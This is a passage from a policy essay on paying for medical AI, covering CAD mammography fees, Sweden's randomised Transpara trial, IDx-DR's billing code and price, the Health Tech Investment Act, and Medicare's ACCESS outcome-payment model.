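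Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States. They started from 38.8 million mammograms a year, about 80 percent of which were for screening. Clinics used CAD on 83 percent of those screening mammograms, or roughly 26 million. By then Medicare paid about $7 per use, and many private insurers paid more than $20. A $400 million total implies an average payment of about $15.50, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of the women had private insurance and how much their insurers paid.

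### What became of the fee

When the 2015 study appeared, Fenton called on Medicare and other payers to stop paying for CAD. Medicare's separate fee ended in 2017, but for a different reason. The CPT panel had deleted the CAD codes and written three new mammography codes that included CAD, and CMS adopted the change. In its fee rule (Federal Register, 2016), CMS discussed coding and the cost of equipment and staff, not whether CAD helped women.

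Under the new codes, CMS kept paying most of what it had paid for mammography and CAD separately. For the radiologist's work, it allowed the old amount for reading a mammogram plus the old amount for CAD. The committee that advises on fees had also recommended new figures for equipment and staff, which could have cut the technical part of the payment by up to half. CMS held off because it feared that a sudden cut would make it harder for women to get screened. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* calculated that the total fee for a screening examination was only somewhat lower than the two separate payments combined.

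Since then Medicare has paid a clinic the same amount whether or not it runs CAD, so clinics no longer earn more by using it. The change mattered less than it would have earlier, because by 2016 over 92 percent of American facilities with digital mammography already had a CAD system.

One commenter on the rule objected that the 2000 law required a separate payment for CAD. CMS replied that the requirement had covered only nine months of 2001 and that it had chosen to keep the rates afterwards. Medicare therefore paid separately for CAD for 15 years without being legally required to. This supports the claim that payment is hard to withdraw, although Medicare cut the fee from $19 to $7 during that time.

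### Did payment prevent a trial?

The story is that payment led clinics to adopt CAD and kept anyone from testing it properly. The timing fits the first claim well. CAD use was under 5 percent after nearly three years on the market and more than five times higher two years later.

But no similar group of clinics went without the fee, so nobody can say how fast CAD would have spread without it. Radiologists had other reasons to want CAD. Missed breast cancers were a common cause of lawsuits, and Diagnostic Imaging put the average judgment at $300,000. The same magazine cited studies suggesting that R2's system could find up to 20,500 additional cancers for every 100,000 that screening already detected. Digital mammography also helped as it spread, because clinics no longer had to scan films before running the software. Use kept growing even as Medicare's fee fell. The fee probably made CAD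 affordable to clinics that already had reasons to buy it.

The second claim is harder to support. Between 1998 and 2000, R2 had no Medicare coverage and stood to gain a large market by getting it. Under a rule that demanded proof, a developer should run its trial at that point, but manufacturers lobbied Congress instead. Requiring proof does little to make developers run trials if they can get coverage without the payer's agreement.

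Medicare also had no evidence process of its own for Congress to override. Until a 2008 law let CMS add preventive services, new screening benefits generally needed an act of Congress. CMS separately reviewed virtual colonoscopy, a scan for bowel cancer, and declined to cover it. Fenton and his co-authors took that as a sign that the agency could apply an evidence standard to screening, but warned that Congress could still add benefits directly. The CAD case therefore shows what happens when legislators mandate payment without reviewing evidence. It is a weaker guide to how Medicare's own reviewers would have judged the software in 2000, though from 2002 onwards CMS could have asked for better proof and did not.

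Several American studies did test CAD in patients. A radiologist read each mammogram without CAD, recorded a conclusion, then looked at the CAD marks and recorded a second conclusion. Some of these studies found about a fifth more cancers with CAD. But the design favours the software, because the second look can only add findings, and a radiologist who expects another look may take less care over the first.

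The one large randomised trial that Lehman and colleagues cite took place in Britain. British screening clinics normally have two people read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two without it. The two approaches performed similarly, so CAD could have saved the health service a reader's time. That saving was of little use to American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and CAD meant an extra step and an extra fee.

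American payers could also have afforded a trial of their own. They spent $400 million a year on CAD, so seven weeks of payments would have covered the $48 million median cost of a pivotal drug trial. But many separate insurers shared that spending, and none of them could have kept the result to itself. The evidence that finally counted against CAD came from researchers funded by the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency that neither sold CAD nor paid for its use.

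### A randomised trial of modern AI in Sweden

Newer mammography software, which uses deep learning, has undergone a much stronger test. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women in the public screening programme to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

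In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so missing more of them would be dangerous. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method narrowly met this standard. The trial showed that the method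 was not much worse on this measure, but could not show that it was better.

The AI method did better on most other measures. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44 percent less reading. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent in the control group, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both. The gain was in invasive cancers and not in DCIS, the reverse of the pattern with the old software.

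Even so, the gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. The trial calculated sensitivity from the cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards. With AI, screening detected 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, but only 0.2 fewer per thousand appeared in the interval. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm, but they all raise the sensitivity figure. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, concludes that the extra cancers point to a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

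The Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of regional cancer centres paid for the trial. Gommers and colleagues list no software company among its funders.

The screening programme had practical reasons to want the answer. Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 to regular screening and needs two readers for each mammogram, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. A region that could safely drop many of the second readings would save staff time, but if the software missed more cancers, the same region would have to treat them at a later stage. It would therefore gain from learning the truth either way, whereas a company or clinic that depends on fees loses income when the result is bad. Interval cancers suit this purpose as the main outcome because the programme needs to know whether it can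 manage with fewer readers.

Yet public screening programmes do not always run trials. Germany's programme also requires two readers and lacks radiologists, but it introduced AI without randomising women, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. In early 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported that the Swedish trial was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have published results. Research funders paid for the Swedish trial, just as the National Cancer Institute paid for Lehman and colleagues' study in the United States, where providers are paid by the scan. Public programmes seem to make trials more attractive and easier to organise, but the trials still need funding.

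### The cost of waiting for proof

Opponents of the strict rule argue for paying early because waiting for proof delays access to useful tools. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first randomised woman to the final results. If AI finds 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, a programme that screens a million women a year would, while waiting for proof, miss about 1,400 cancers a year that AI would have found at screening.

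Device makers have also argued that coverage need not depend on controlled trials alone. The law that created the CAD payment required Medicare to consider clinical experience as well as scientific evidence, and an industry summary, *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, welcomed the provision for this reason. But clinical experience is a poor guide for screening. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year will see about ten women with cancer. If CAD had found a fifth more, that would have been two extra cancers a year, too few for the radiologist to distinguish from luck. Thousands of American radiologists used CAD for over a decade without settling whether it worked.

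Supporters of requiring proof first can also point out that nobody has to wait for a trial to end before acting on its results. The Swedish researchers published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed that radiologists using AI found at least as many cancers as before. The results on detection and workload also came out before those on interval cancers. By January 2026, many Swedish regions had started using AI in screening. A payer could likewise cover a product after a good interim result and confirm the decision when the trial ends.

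Software updates are a harder problem. The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and the developer has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on stored mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the two versions were practically the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. If payers demanded a new trial for every version, developers would rarely have a current product that qualified for payment, but accepting the old trial without question would mean paying for a version that had never been tried on patients.

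A workable rule would require a full trial when the software takes on a new role, such as replacing a second reader, and a comparison on stored images when only the version changes. Stored images are a reasonable check for a new version because the trial has already shown how radiologists and patients fare when the software does that job. CAD had not been through such a trial in the United States, so payers could learn very little from its good results on test images.

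## The case for paying early

Paying only for proven products works if developers can afford to prove theirs, and supporters of early payment doubt that many can. They want payers to start paying soon after FDA authorisation, at a predictable rate, and to let evidence about patients accumulate while doctors use the product. They also argue that waiting causes harm. CMS took a similar position in the roadmap it released in November 2026. According to Bettelheim, the agency chose "better than today" as its standard for AI in clinical settings and weighed the technology's risks against the delays and avoidable errors of existing care.

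### Who wants early payment, and why

In December 2025 the US health department asked how it could speed up the use of AI in patient care. AdvaMed (2026), the world's largest association of medical device manufacturers, replied that unclear payment rules were keeping AI from Medicare patients. AdvaMed's members would earn much of the money that clearer rules would release. AdvaMed said that many payers treat a service with a temporary billing code as experimental, so they pay nothing or far less than the service costs. Qualifying for a permanent code can take years. A developer's income is therefore lowest in the years when it most needs money for studies.

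The arithmetic for the eye company left out this problem by assuming that the company had $10 million to spend. If payers insist on a positive trial, testing earns the company $9.2 million on average. But the company first has to spend the $10 million, sell nothing for a year and accept a 40 percent chance of getting none of the money back. A large manufacturer can spread that risk across many products. A start-up with one product has to persuade investors to take the risk, and they may refuse or demand most of the profit. If payers paid from the start, the company would take in $8 million during the year of the trial.

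AdvaMed's best example of a well-tested product is GI Genius, which marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy and is made by Medtronic, a large manufacturer. AdvaMed counts eight randomised trials of it but does not explain what role payment played in them.

AdvaMed also wants Medicare to hold prices in the hospital outpatient system steady for five years. Hospitals sometimes misreport costs or leave them out, and AdvaMed says the resulting swings in price have discouraged buyers. Five years would also allow time to collect and analyse data while hospitals adopt the software.

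Wide use can reveal problems that a trial misses. Suppose the eye algorithm fails badly on one patient in 2,000, perhaps because of an unusual eye condition. A trial of 900 patients has about a 36 percent chance of including at least one such patient, while a year of ordinary use, with 200,000 examinations, would include about 100.

Someone still has to find those 100 patients, and AdvaMed is reluctant to have anyone new do it. It told the health department that the closer monitoring after sale in the FDA's draft advice would impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. It also opposed new systems for third parties to evaluate AI tools, preferring standards that industry helps to write. AdvaMed points out that manufacturers already have safety duties after a product goes on sale. But if payment comes before the evidence, someone must have a duty to collect that evidence.

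The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), answering the same request, reported that developers, like health systems, often prioritize administrative software, such as programs that help hospitals bill more effectively. Some developers avoid making medical claims, or present a product as a general wellness tool, so that the FDA has no authority over it. "Ambient scribes", which turn recorded conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, are among the most widely adopted AI tools in patient care, but the Center describes the evidence on whether they save time as limited.

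If a strict payment rule leads a developer to abandon an eye algorithm and write billing software instead, the hospital gets a tool that no regulator has asked anyone to test, and patients do not get a better-tested eye algorithm.

Hospitals make a related complaint. AAMC (2026), the association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, reported that uncertain reimbursement and an unclear return on investment were holding back adoption. The American Hospital Association also wrote to the department, and Bettelheim reports that providers consider Medicare's policies too narrow for the AI equipment now available. Hospitals buy the software and would collect any new fee, so a separate payment would move the cost from their budgets to Medicare's.

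The Center's account carries more weight than the trade groups' because the Center sells no devices and would not collect the fees. It does have a policy to promote, since it recommended in 2025 that Medicare pay for the value of services instead of their volume. Its account also relies partly on interviews, and the Center doesn't say how many developers gave up a clinical product for an administrative one. The Center blames the cost and uncertainty of FDA review as well as weak reimbursement, and early payment would not shorten that review. It also doesn't endorse separate fees as the remedy, and it warns that new technology often raises health spending.

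### A bill to guarantee payment

The fullest version of early payment is the *Health Tech Investment Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress. It would apply to "algorithm-based healthcare services" in hospital outpatient departments. To qualify, a service must use an FDA-cleared or FDA-approved device that uses AI or similar software to produce clinical results, which a practitioner then uses in screening, detection, diagnosis or treatment. The health secretary could add similar services. A family doctor's office is outside the hospital outpatient system, so the bill would not help pay for the eye algorithm there.

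Medicare would have to place each qualifying service in one of its temporary "new technology" payment groups. It would choose the group based on costs the manufacturer submits, including the price of the software, staff time and overheads. It would have to keep the service there for at least five years, instead of the present two or three, and longer if it still lacked enough claims data to set an ordinary rate.

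The bill would also relax the usual requirement that a service be a distinct procedure with a beginning, a middle and an end. Much software fails this test, since a program that analyses a scan the hospital was taking anyway, for example, is hard to describe as a distinct procedure. The bill would let such programs qualify if they need extra resources.

The bill requires no evidence beyond what the FDA and existing payment rules already require. A developer would not have to show that patients benefit, at the start or end of the five years. The claims data would show how often hospitals billed for the service and what they charged, but not whether a flagged patient had the disease or received treatment for it.

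Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Marsha Blackburn introduced the bill in April 2025. Two months later, AdvaMed and 22 other organisations endorsed it, arguing that doctors hesitate to adopt AI when they cannot predict payment, according to AuntMinnie's *Support builds for medical AI reimbursement bill*. In June 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *Health Tech Investment Act*, still listed the Senate bill with the Finance Committee, and listed a House version, introduced in November 2025, with two House committees. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

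CMS has moved some way in the same direction. According to Auble, its July 2026 proposal renamed these products "Software as a Medical Service" and planned to place them temporarily in the new technology groups. CMS can change such a policy in a later annual rule, whereas the bill would bind it for at least five years per product.

### IDx-DR and billing code 92229

Supporters of early payment often cite a real product much like the hypothetical eye algorithm. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Staff at a primary care or diabetes clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a partly automated camera, and the software reports a result during the visit. Only patients with an abnormal result go on to an eye specialist. Michael Abràmoff, an eye specialist at the University of Iowa, founded the company behind the product, Digital Diagnostics, which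 was originally called IDx.

In 2017 the company completed a trial of 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. The reference answers came from experts at a separate reading centre, who graded more detailed images of the same eyes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent among the 819 patients with complete data, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that the company had set in advance. The company had also registered the trial beforehand and planned tests of whether accuracy differed by race, ethnicity or sex.

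Few imaging products undergo this kind of clinical validation, in which ordinary staff examine real patients in the intended setting. The study did not test clinical utility, because every patient had both examinations and nobody compared their later care with that of patients without access to the software.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route. In May 2019 the CPT panel created code 92229, the first for an autonomous AI service, and the American Diabetes Association endorsed autonomous AI for diabetic eye examinations in its 2020 standards of care. CMS set a national rate of $45 to $64 per examination, depending mainly on region, which took effect in January 2022. Private insurers often set their own rates as a percentage above Medicare's.

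Clinics had another financial reason to use the software. Insurers and medical groups earn rewards based on the share of their diabetic patients who have a documented eye examination, with a target of at least 80 percent, and an examination by the software counts.

### How the company arrived at $55

*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company chose its price and compares five ways of pricing an AI service. The paper states that Abràmoff and one co-author have a financial interest in payment for AI and that the others do not.

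| Method | What the price reflects | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Costs that arise if patients go without the service | Unlikely to save money |
| Substitution | What payers already pay a human for the same work | Unlikely to save money |
| Marginal cost | The cost of examining one more patient | Too low to keep a developer in business |
| Total cost of ownership | Research, testing and running costs together | Affordable only to the richest health systems |
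| Access-maximising value | Current spending, shared among everyone who needs the service | Preferred |

The preferred method starts from what payers already spend. Let *n* be the number of patients who need an examination, *c* the share who get one, and *v* the price of an examination by a specialist. Payers now spend *v* × *c* × *n*. If the software examined all *n* patients for the same total, the price for each would be

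*v* × *c* × *n* ÷ *n* = *v* × *c*

Medicare's median payment for a specialist's eye examination was $175 in 2015, and about 30 percent of Medicare patients with diabetes were having one. The formula gives $52.50, and the company settled on $55. A more expensive camera would have made accurate software easier to write but pushed the cost per patient above that target. The company therefore used a cheaper camera and spent more on developing the algorithm, a cost it could spread over many patients.

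The formula is a sensible way to stop wider access from raising the bill for examinations, but it leaves out the cost of follow-up visits. In the hypothetical clinic with 1,000 diabetic patients, the algorithm flagged 180. If all of them saw a specialist at $175 each, payers would spend $31,500 on top of the $52,500 for the software. Abràmoff and colleagues treat these costs as a separate matter for existing payment rules. The extra visits may be well worth the money, since half of the 180 patients are ill, but total spending would rise by 60 percent.

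The price also falls where patients most need the software. If 80 percent of patients already had the examination, the formula would allow $140 per patient, compared with $52.50 when only 30 percent do. Neither *v* nor *c* depends on how well the developer tested its product.

CMS's own method starts from the resources a service uses, so the fact that its range of $45 to $64 includes $55 does not show that the agency used the formula. A clinic that paid the company $55 per patient and received $45 from Medicare would lose $10 per patient, so the Medicare fee alone would not persuade every clinic to buy.

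### Did payment bring about the trials?

The company was probably counting on payment when it ran the 2017 trial. It had to choose its camera before the trial, and if Abràmoff and colleagues are right about how it chose, it was already planning around a fee per patient. Investors would be unlikely to have backed the product without the prospect of payment.

But no payer had promised to pay. The billing code came two years after the trial, and the national rate more than four years after. IDx paid for a prospective trial without guaranteed payment, which counts against the claim that developers cannot. It is only one company, though, and nobody has counted those that ran out of money before reaching that point.

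The FDA's demand explains the kind of trial IDx ran better than payment does. IDx-DR was the first product of its type and worked without a doctor, so a mistake could send a patient home untreated. The FDA also turns down more than half of De Novo applications, by AdvaMed's estimate, while over 80 percent of 510(k) submissions succeed. In the terms used for the eye company, *G* was the whole business, because IDx would have had nothing to sell without a convincing trial.

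Makers of other imaging software also hoped Medicare would pay for their products, but most went through 510(k) and usually tested on stored images. The comparison with IDx is imperfect, since an autonomous product has a better claim to its own fee than one that assists a doctor, and IDx may have expected more from a good result. Still, all of these companies hoped for payment, and only IDx faced a demand for a prospective trial.

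A later trial of the software, called ACCESS but unrelated to Medicare's ACCESS payment model, came closer to testing utility. Wolf, Channa and colleagues, who included Abràmoff, reported it in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). They randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at one university's diabetes centre to receive either the AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist with a scripted explanation of why they should go.

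Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the 83 in the referral group. Full completion was almost inevitable in the AI group because staff did the examination on the spot. The follow-up visits are more informative. The software gave 25 patients an abnormal result, and 16 of them went on to see a specialist. A similar number, about 18, saw one in the referral group, but the visits in the AI group went to patients with a warning sign. The trial did not measure effects on eyesight, which would take many years to detect in young people.

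Medicare's fee is unlikely to have prompted this trial, although Wolf and colleagues published the results two years after the national rate began, as supporters of early payment would expect. Medicare mainly insures people over 65, and the trial's patients were 21 or younger. Wolf had also published a cost-effectiveness analysis of the software for children in 2020 and a study of its use in young people in 2021, before the rate existed. The trial does support the weaker claim that researchers can learn more about a product once it is on the market and clinics can use it.

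### Equal pay for unequal evidence

The main objection to guaranteed payment is that the least-tested product gets it on the same terms as the best-tested one. Under the Health Tech Investment Act, software that its developer had tested only on stored scans would get the same five years of payment as software tested in a randomised trial. Shared billing codes such as 92229 already apply the same terms to all the products they cover, however well tested.

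Supporters of early payment reply that the FDA has already excluded products that do not work. Abràmoff and colleagues agree that payers should not reward AI without health benefits, and they rely on several "guardrails" to prevent this, including FDA review, medical societies' standards of care and the CPT panel's assessment. Those checks were demanding for IDx-DR, which was new and worked without a doctor, but they are less demanding for a program cleared through 510(k) because it resembles an older one. A payer that relies on FDA authorisation accepts whatever standard the FDA applied to that product.

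An underrated advantage of guaranteed payment is that it reduces what a company stands to lose from a trial. Suppose the eye company were certain of five years' payment and clinics kept using its software whatever a trial found. It would earn $40 million without a trial and $30 million with one, so testing would cost it $10 million, compared with $22.8 million where a bad result ends sales. If a public body paid for the trial, the company would have no financial reason to refuse. The drawback is that payers might spend four years buying software that a trial had shown to be useless. The bill's guarantee would be weaker than this, because CMS could still refuse to cover the service and hospitals could stop using it.

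Guaranteed early payment removes a company's reason to refuse a trial but doesn't give it a reason to run one. Payers could provide that reason by paying everyone early and paying more after a positive trial. If the early payment continued even after a failed trial, the eye company would break even on its $10 million trial with an extra $21 per use over the remaining four years, about half of the $40 it already earns. If payers stopped paying after a failed trial, the extra would have to be $47.50 to make up for the risk of losing all payment. Neither the Health Tech Investment Act nor code 92229 offers a higher fee for better evidence.

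## The case for paying for results instead of use

A higher fee for better evidence would still be paid per examination. People who want payment to depend on results object that a fee per use rewards volume, which software can produce at almost no extra cost. They want payers to pay for a measured result, or to give the provider a fixed sum and let it buy whatever tools it finds useful. Either way, the provider loses money on a tool that does nothing, so it has a reason to find out whether the tool works.

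Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, explain that a fee risks encouraging overuse when it exceeds the combined value of the benefit to the patient and the time the software saves the doctor. Suppose one examination a year by the eye algorithm is worth $200 to a diabetic patient, and a repeat a month later is worth $2. A clinic that collects $55 each time earns as much from the repeat as from the first. Payers can refuse to pay for repeats, but somebody has to write and enforce that rule for every product. The problem also grows over time, because computing gets cheaper while the fee stays the same unless competition or the payer lowers it.

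Parikh and Helmchen wrote soon after Medicare began paying for AI, and said it might take years to learn whether Medicare's fees had caused overuse. Their evidence came from older technology, such as a finding that lower fees went along with fewer unnecessary scans in chronic diseases. The spread of CAD after Medicare started paying for it fits the same pattern. CMS administrator Mehmet Oz warned in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, according to Hughes's *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026).

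Fees can discourage useful software too. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) gives the example of software that could follow the readings of a patient with high blood pressure at home and adjust the dose between visits. A clinic that earns its income from visits would lose money by installing it.

### Five alternatives to a fee per use

Parikh and Helmchen propose five other ways to pay, and each would give somebody a reason to run a different kind of test.

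The simplest option is to pay nothing extra for AI. A hospital would buy the software out of its ordinary income, and could share the risk with the manufacturer by contract. One maker of implants that correct the heart's rhythm has offered rebates of up to 45 percent when a patient needs a repeat procedure. Hospitals would then have reason to validate the software locally and compare their costs before and after installing it, but they would look mainly at their own finances. Parikh and Helmchen note that AI might pay for itself partly through extra procedures that follow from earlier diagnosis. A hospital that earns a fee per procedure could therefore test whether the software brings in more work without testing whether patients benefit. Parikh and Helmchen also concede that a lack of payment can hold back a good technology in its early years.

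Payers could instead reward outcomes. Parikh and Helmchen suggest paying more for stroke-detection software if studies after its release keep showing an effect, either on how fast patients reach surgery or on how well they recover. England's NHS has used a mild version of this for hospital care in general, withholding 2.5 percent of the payment until a hospital meets agreed goals. The testing this encourages depends on what the payer requires. Requiring a study that shows an effect will produce evidence of clinical utility, while requiring only a good number will lead hospitals to work on improving that number.

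Parikh and Helmchen's third proposal is an advance market commitment. The term usually means a promise to buy a future product at a set price, but they describe something closer to a prize. The payer names a problem, publishes its requirements and pays the first developer to meet them, and the developer makes its code public. Developers would run exactly the required tests, and run them before any sale. A prize could also solve the problem of rivals who share a billing code. The eye company expected to lose $0.4 million on a trial that would help its rivals as much as itself. A prize of about $700,000 for a successful trial would have made the trial worth running, provided that publishing the code did not reduce the company's market share further. Once a developer has won, though, the prize gives nobody a reason to test the next version.

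A time-limited add-on, by contrast, creates pressure to test a product when the extra payment ends. Medicare pays extra for certain new kidney-failure drugs for two or three years, studies the claims, and then folds the cost into its fixed payment for dialysis. Clinics must then cover the drug out of that payment and may ask what it does for them. As with the Health Tech Investment Act, the claims are enough to set a rate but don't show whether patients benefit. Hospitals' add-on payments for inpatient technology follow a similar timetable.

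The last proposal is to pay more for software that works across different hospitals and groups of patients. A program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may do well at the hospital whose records trained it and badly elsewhere. To earn the higher payment, developers would clinically validate their software at many sites and report accuracy separately for groups underrepresented in the training data. This proposal comes closest to paying more for better evidence, although the evidence would be about accuracy, not benefit to patients.

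Parikh and Helmchen argue from precedents in drugs and devices, and do not estimate how much testing any of the five would produce.

### Would buyers test, or just not buy?

PHTI's July 2026 report came from a workshop on payment held two months earlier, attended by people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. The organisers did not allow remarks to be attributed to speakers, so readers can't tell which conclusions came from people who would receive the payments.

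The participants thought fixed payments and quality bonuses suited AI better than fees, but doubted that these payments would lead many providers to adopt it. A provider has to pay for licences, retrain staff and reorganise their work before it sees any return, and much of the return may go to others. Most providers also deal with several payers, and will not redesign care for the few patients whose insurer pays a fixed sum. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that let them share in savings on their patients' care. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, and they used it to supplement ordinary care.

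This weakens the claim that a buyer with its own money at stake will test. Testing costs money, and if a hospital expects to keep only part of the gain, the cheapest option is not to use the product. PHTI would respond by setting rates high enough at first to attract providers, then lowering them as costs fall and evidence accumulates. It would also withhold part of the payment until results arrive, and pay only where AI improves on what the health system would have achieved without it.

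### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays

PHTI calls Medicare's ACCESS model the most concrete step so far toward payment that suits AI. It began on 5 July 2026 with more than 150 participating organisations and will run for ten years. According to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, an organisation enrols patients with chronic conditions, receives a fixed yearly payment for each, and decides how to care for them. Organisations do not have to use AI, but the payments are low enough to make automation attractive. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the amounts and targets through 2027.

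| Group of conditions | Who can enrol | Main targets for the year | Maximum first-year payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with two of abnormal cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes | Systolic pressure below 130 or down by 15; body mass index below 30 without a gain of over 5% in weight, or weight down by 5%; cholesterol and blood sugar where relevant | $360 |
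| Heart, kidney and metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate kidney disease or narrowed arteries | Similar, with a separate blood sugar target for diabetes; kidney tests where relevant | $420 |
| Muscles and joints | People with pain lasting over three months | Less pain and better function, by questionnaire | $180 |
| Mental health | People with depression or anxiety | Fewer symptoms, by questionnaire | $180 |

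A patient counts as a success only if the organisation reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. For a patient with high blood pressure, Medicare's share of the $360 payment is $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays $24 a month for the first six months and withholds the other $144 until the year is over.

The organisation receives the full amount if at least half its patients succeed. Below that, Medicare reduces the payment in proportion, so an organisation with a 40 percent success rate gets 80 percent of the money. Medicare never cuts more than half the payment this way, so an organisation whose patients all miss their targets still keeps the first $144 for each, though CMS can remove the organisation from the programme. Medicare can also cut payment by up to a quarter if more than a tenth of patients start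 duplicate treatment elsewhere. If both cuts apply, Medicare makes only the larger one.

These rules reward improvement only within a certain range. An organisation with 1,000 such patients and a 40 percent success rate earns $230,400 from Medicare. Software that raised the rate to 50 percent would bring in another $57,600. At an organisation already on 55 percent, the same ten-point gain would bring in nothing, and it would earn more by spending less on care. Its managers would want to know whether a cheaper program could keep half the patients on target. CMS tries to offset this by publishing each organisation's results, adjusted for how sick its patients are, and says it will raise the threshold in later years.

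Still, an ACCESS organisation that pays for a useless program has less money left, so unlike clinics that used CAD, it has a reason to drop the program. Trials would also cost it less than usual because it already collects the readings. It could give a program to half its new patients and compare their readings with those of the other half. But it doesn't have to publish the results, which would be most useful to its competitors.

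An organisation also has little reason to care about outcomes that Medicare does not measure. ACCESS covers diabetes, but none of its targets concerns eyesight. Even if the eye company had the best trial in its field, it could have nothing to offer an ACCESS organisation that considers only its payment.

### Why meeting a target is not a trial

Blood pressure varies from one reading to the next, and people tend to seek treatment when theirs is high. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 135, with a standard deviation of 10 between readings, and the patient enrols after a reading of 142. Without treatment, a single reading at the end of the year has a 31 percent chance of falling below 130. An organisation that took four independent readings and submitted the lowest would raise that chance to 77 percent.

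The reporting rules leave some room for this. An organisation can submit the final blood pressure any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, and a later rise doesn't cancel an earlier success. But CMS collects the later readings for audits, so it could spot organisations whose patients get worse soon after they qualify.

Organisations can also improve their results by choosing patients. Someone who starts at 160 has to drop 15 points, while someone who starts at 132 has to drop only three, and both bring in the same money. An organisation also gets the full first-year sum for patients with heart, kidney or metabolic conditions who already meet every target, if another clinician referred them. CMS anticipated part of the problem. It counts a 15-point drop as success, so organisations can still succeed with very sick patients. It also counts patients who drop out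 as failures, and does not let organisations exclude a whole condition.

Rare harms would barely affect payment. Suppose a program that suggests drug doses makes a dangerous error for one patient in 2,000. An organisation with 2,000 patients and a 60 percent success rate would expect one such error a year and would lose no payment because of it. The blood pressure target has no lower limit, so a patient who faints because her pressure falls too far can count as a success. CMS says it will look for signs of overtreatment in claims and clinical data. That should catch an organisation that habitually overtreats, but perhaps not a single dangerous error.

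Even a real improvement may not come from the software. A patient might get a new app, calls from a nurse, a blood pressure cuff and different drugs in the same month. Medicare pays for the drugs separately, so an organisation could meet its weight targets with expensive medicines that it doesn't have to fund. PHTI accepts outcome payment for high blood pressure, where the result is measurable and easier to trace to treatment. It is more doubtful about primary care, the administration's next target for ACCESS, where patients have several conditions and see several providers.

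### The comparison group

The target alone could not separate these explanations, but ACCESS also has a randomised control group. When an organisation checks a patient's eligibility, CMS randomly assigns the patient to ACCESS or the control group, in a ratio of nine to one during the first year. Patients in the control group keep their ordinary Medicare care and cannot join that part of ACCESS for 12 months. People who volunteer for a digital programme may be unusually motivated, and random assignment puts them in both groups.

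A trial described by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, shows that a tool can change care without improving results. Patients with high blood pressure received automated text messages reminding them to check it. Clinicians changed medication more often for those with high readings, which looked like better care, but after six months blood pressure control was no better than in the group without the messages.

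The ACCESS evaluation will use Medicare claims, surveys and other data. Claims are good for comparing spending and hospital admissions but are a poor source of blood pressure readings, and organisations send CMS those readings only for patients they have enrolled. Unless CMS also measures blood pressure in the control group, it may be least able to compare the outcome that decides payment.

The evaluation will also provide better evidence about ACCESS as a whole than about any organisation or program in it. An organisation that checked 1,000 eligible patients would have about 100 in the control group, and chance could move the difference in success rates by ten percentage points either way. After the first year, CMS may change the ratio of patients in the program to patients in the control group, or drop the control group, depending on enrolment and on whether it can already detect an effect.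 Dropping it would be a mistake if the software keeps changing, because a result from 2026 would be weak evidence about the programs that patients use in 2030.

### Letting devices in before FDA authorisation

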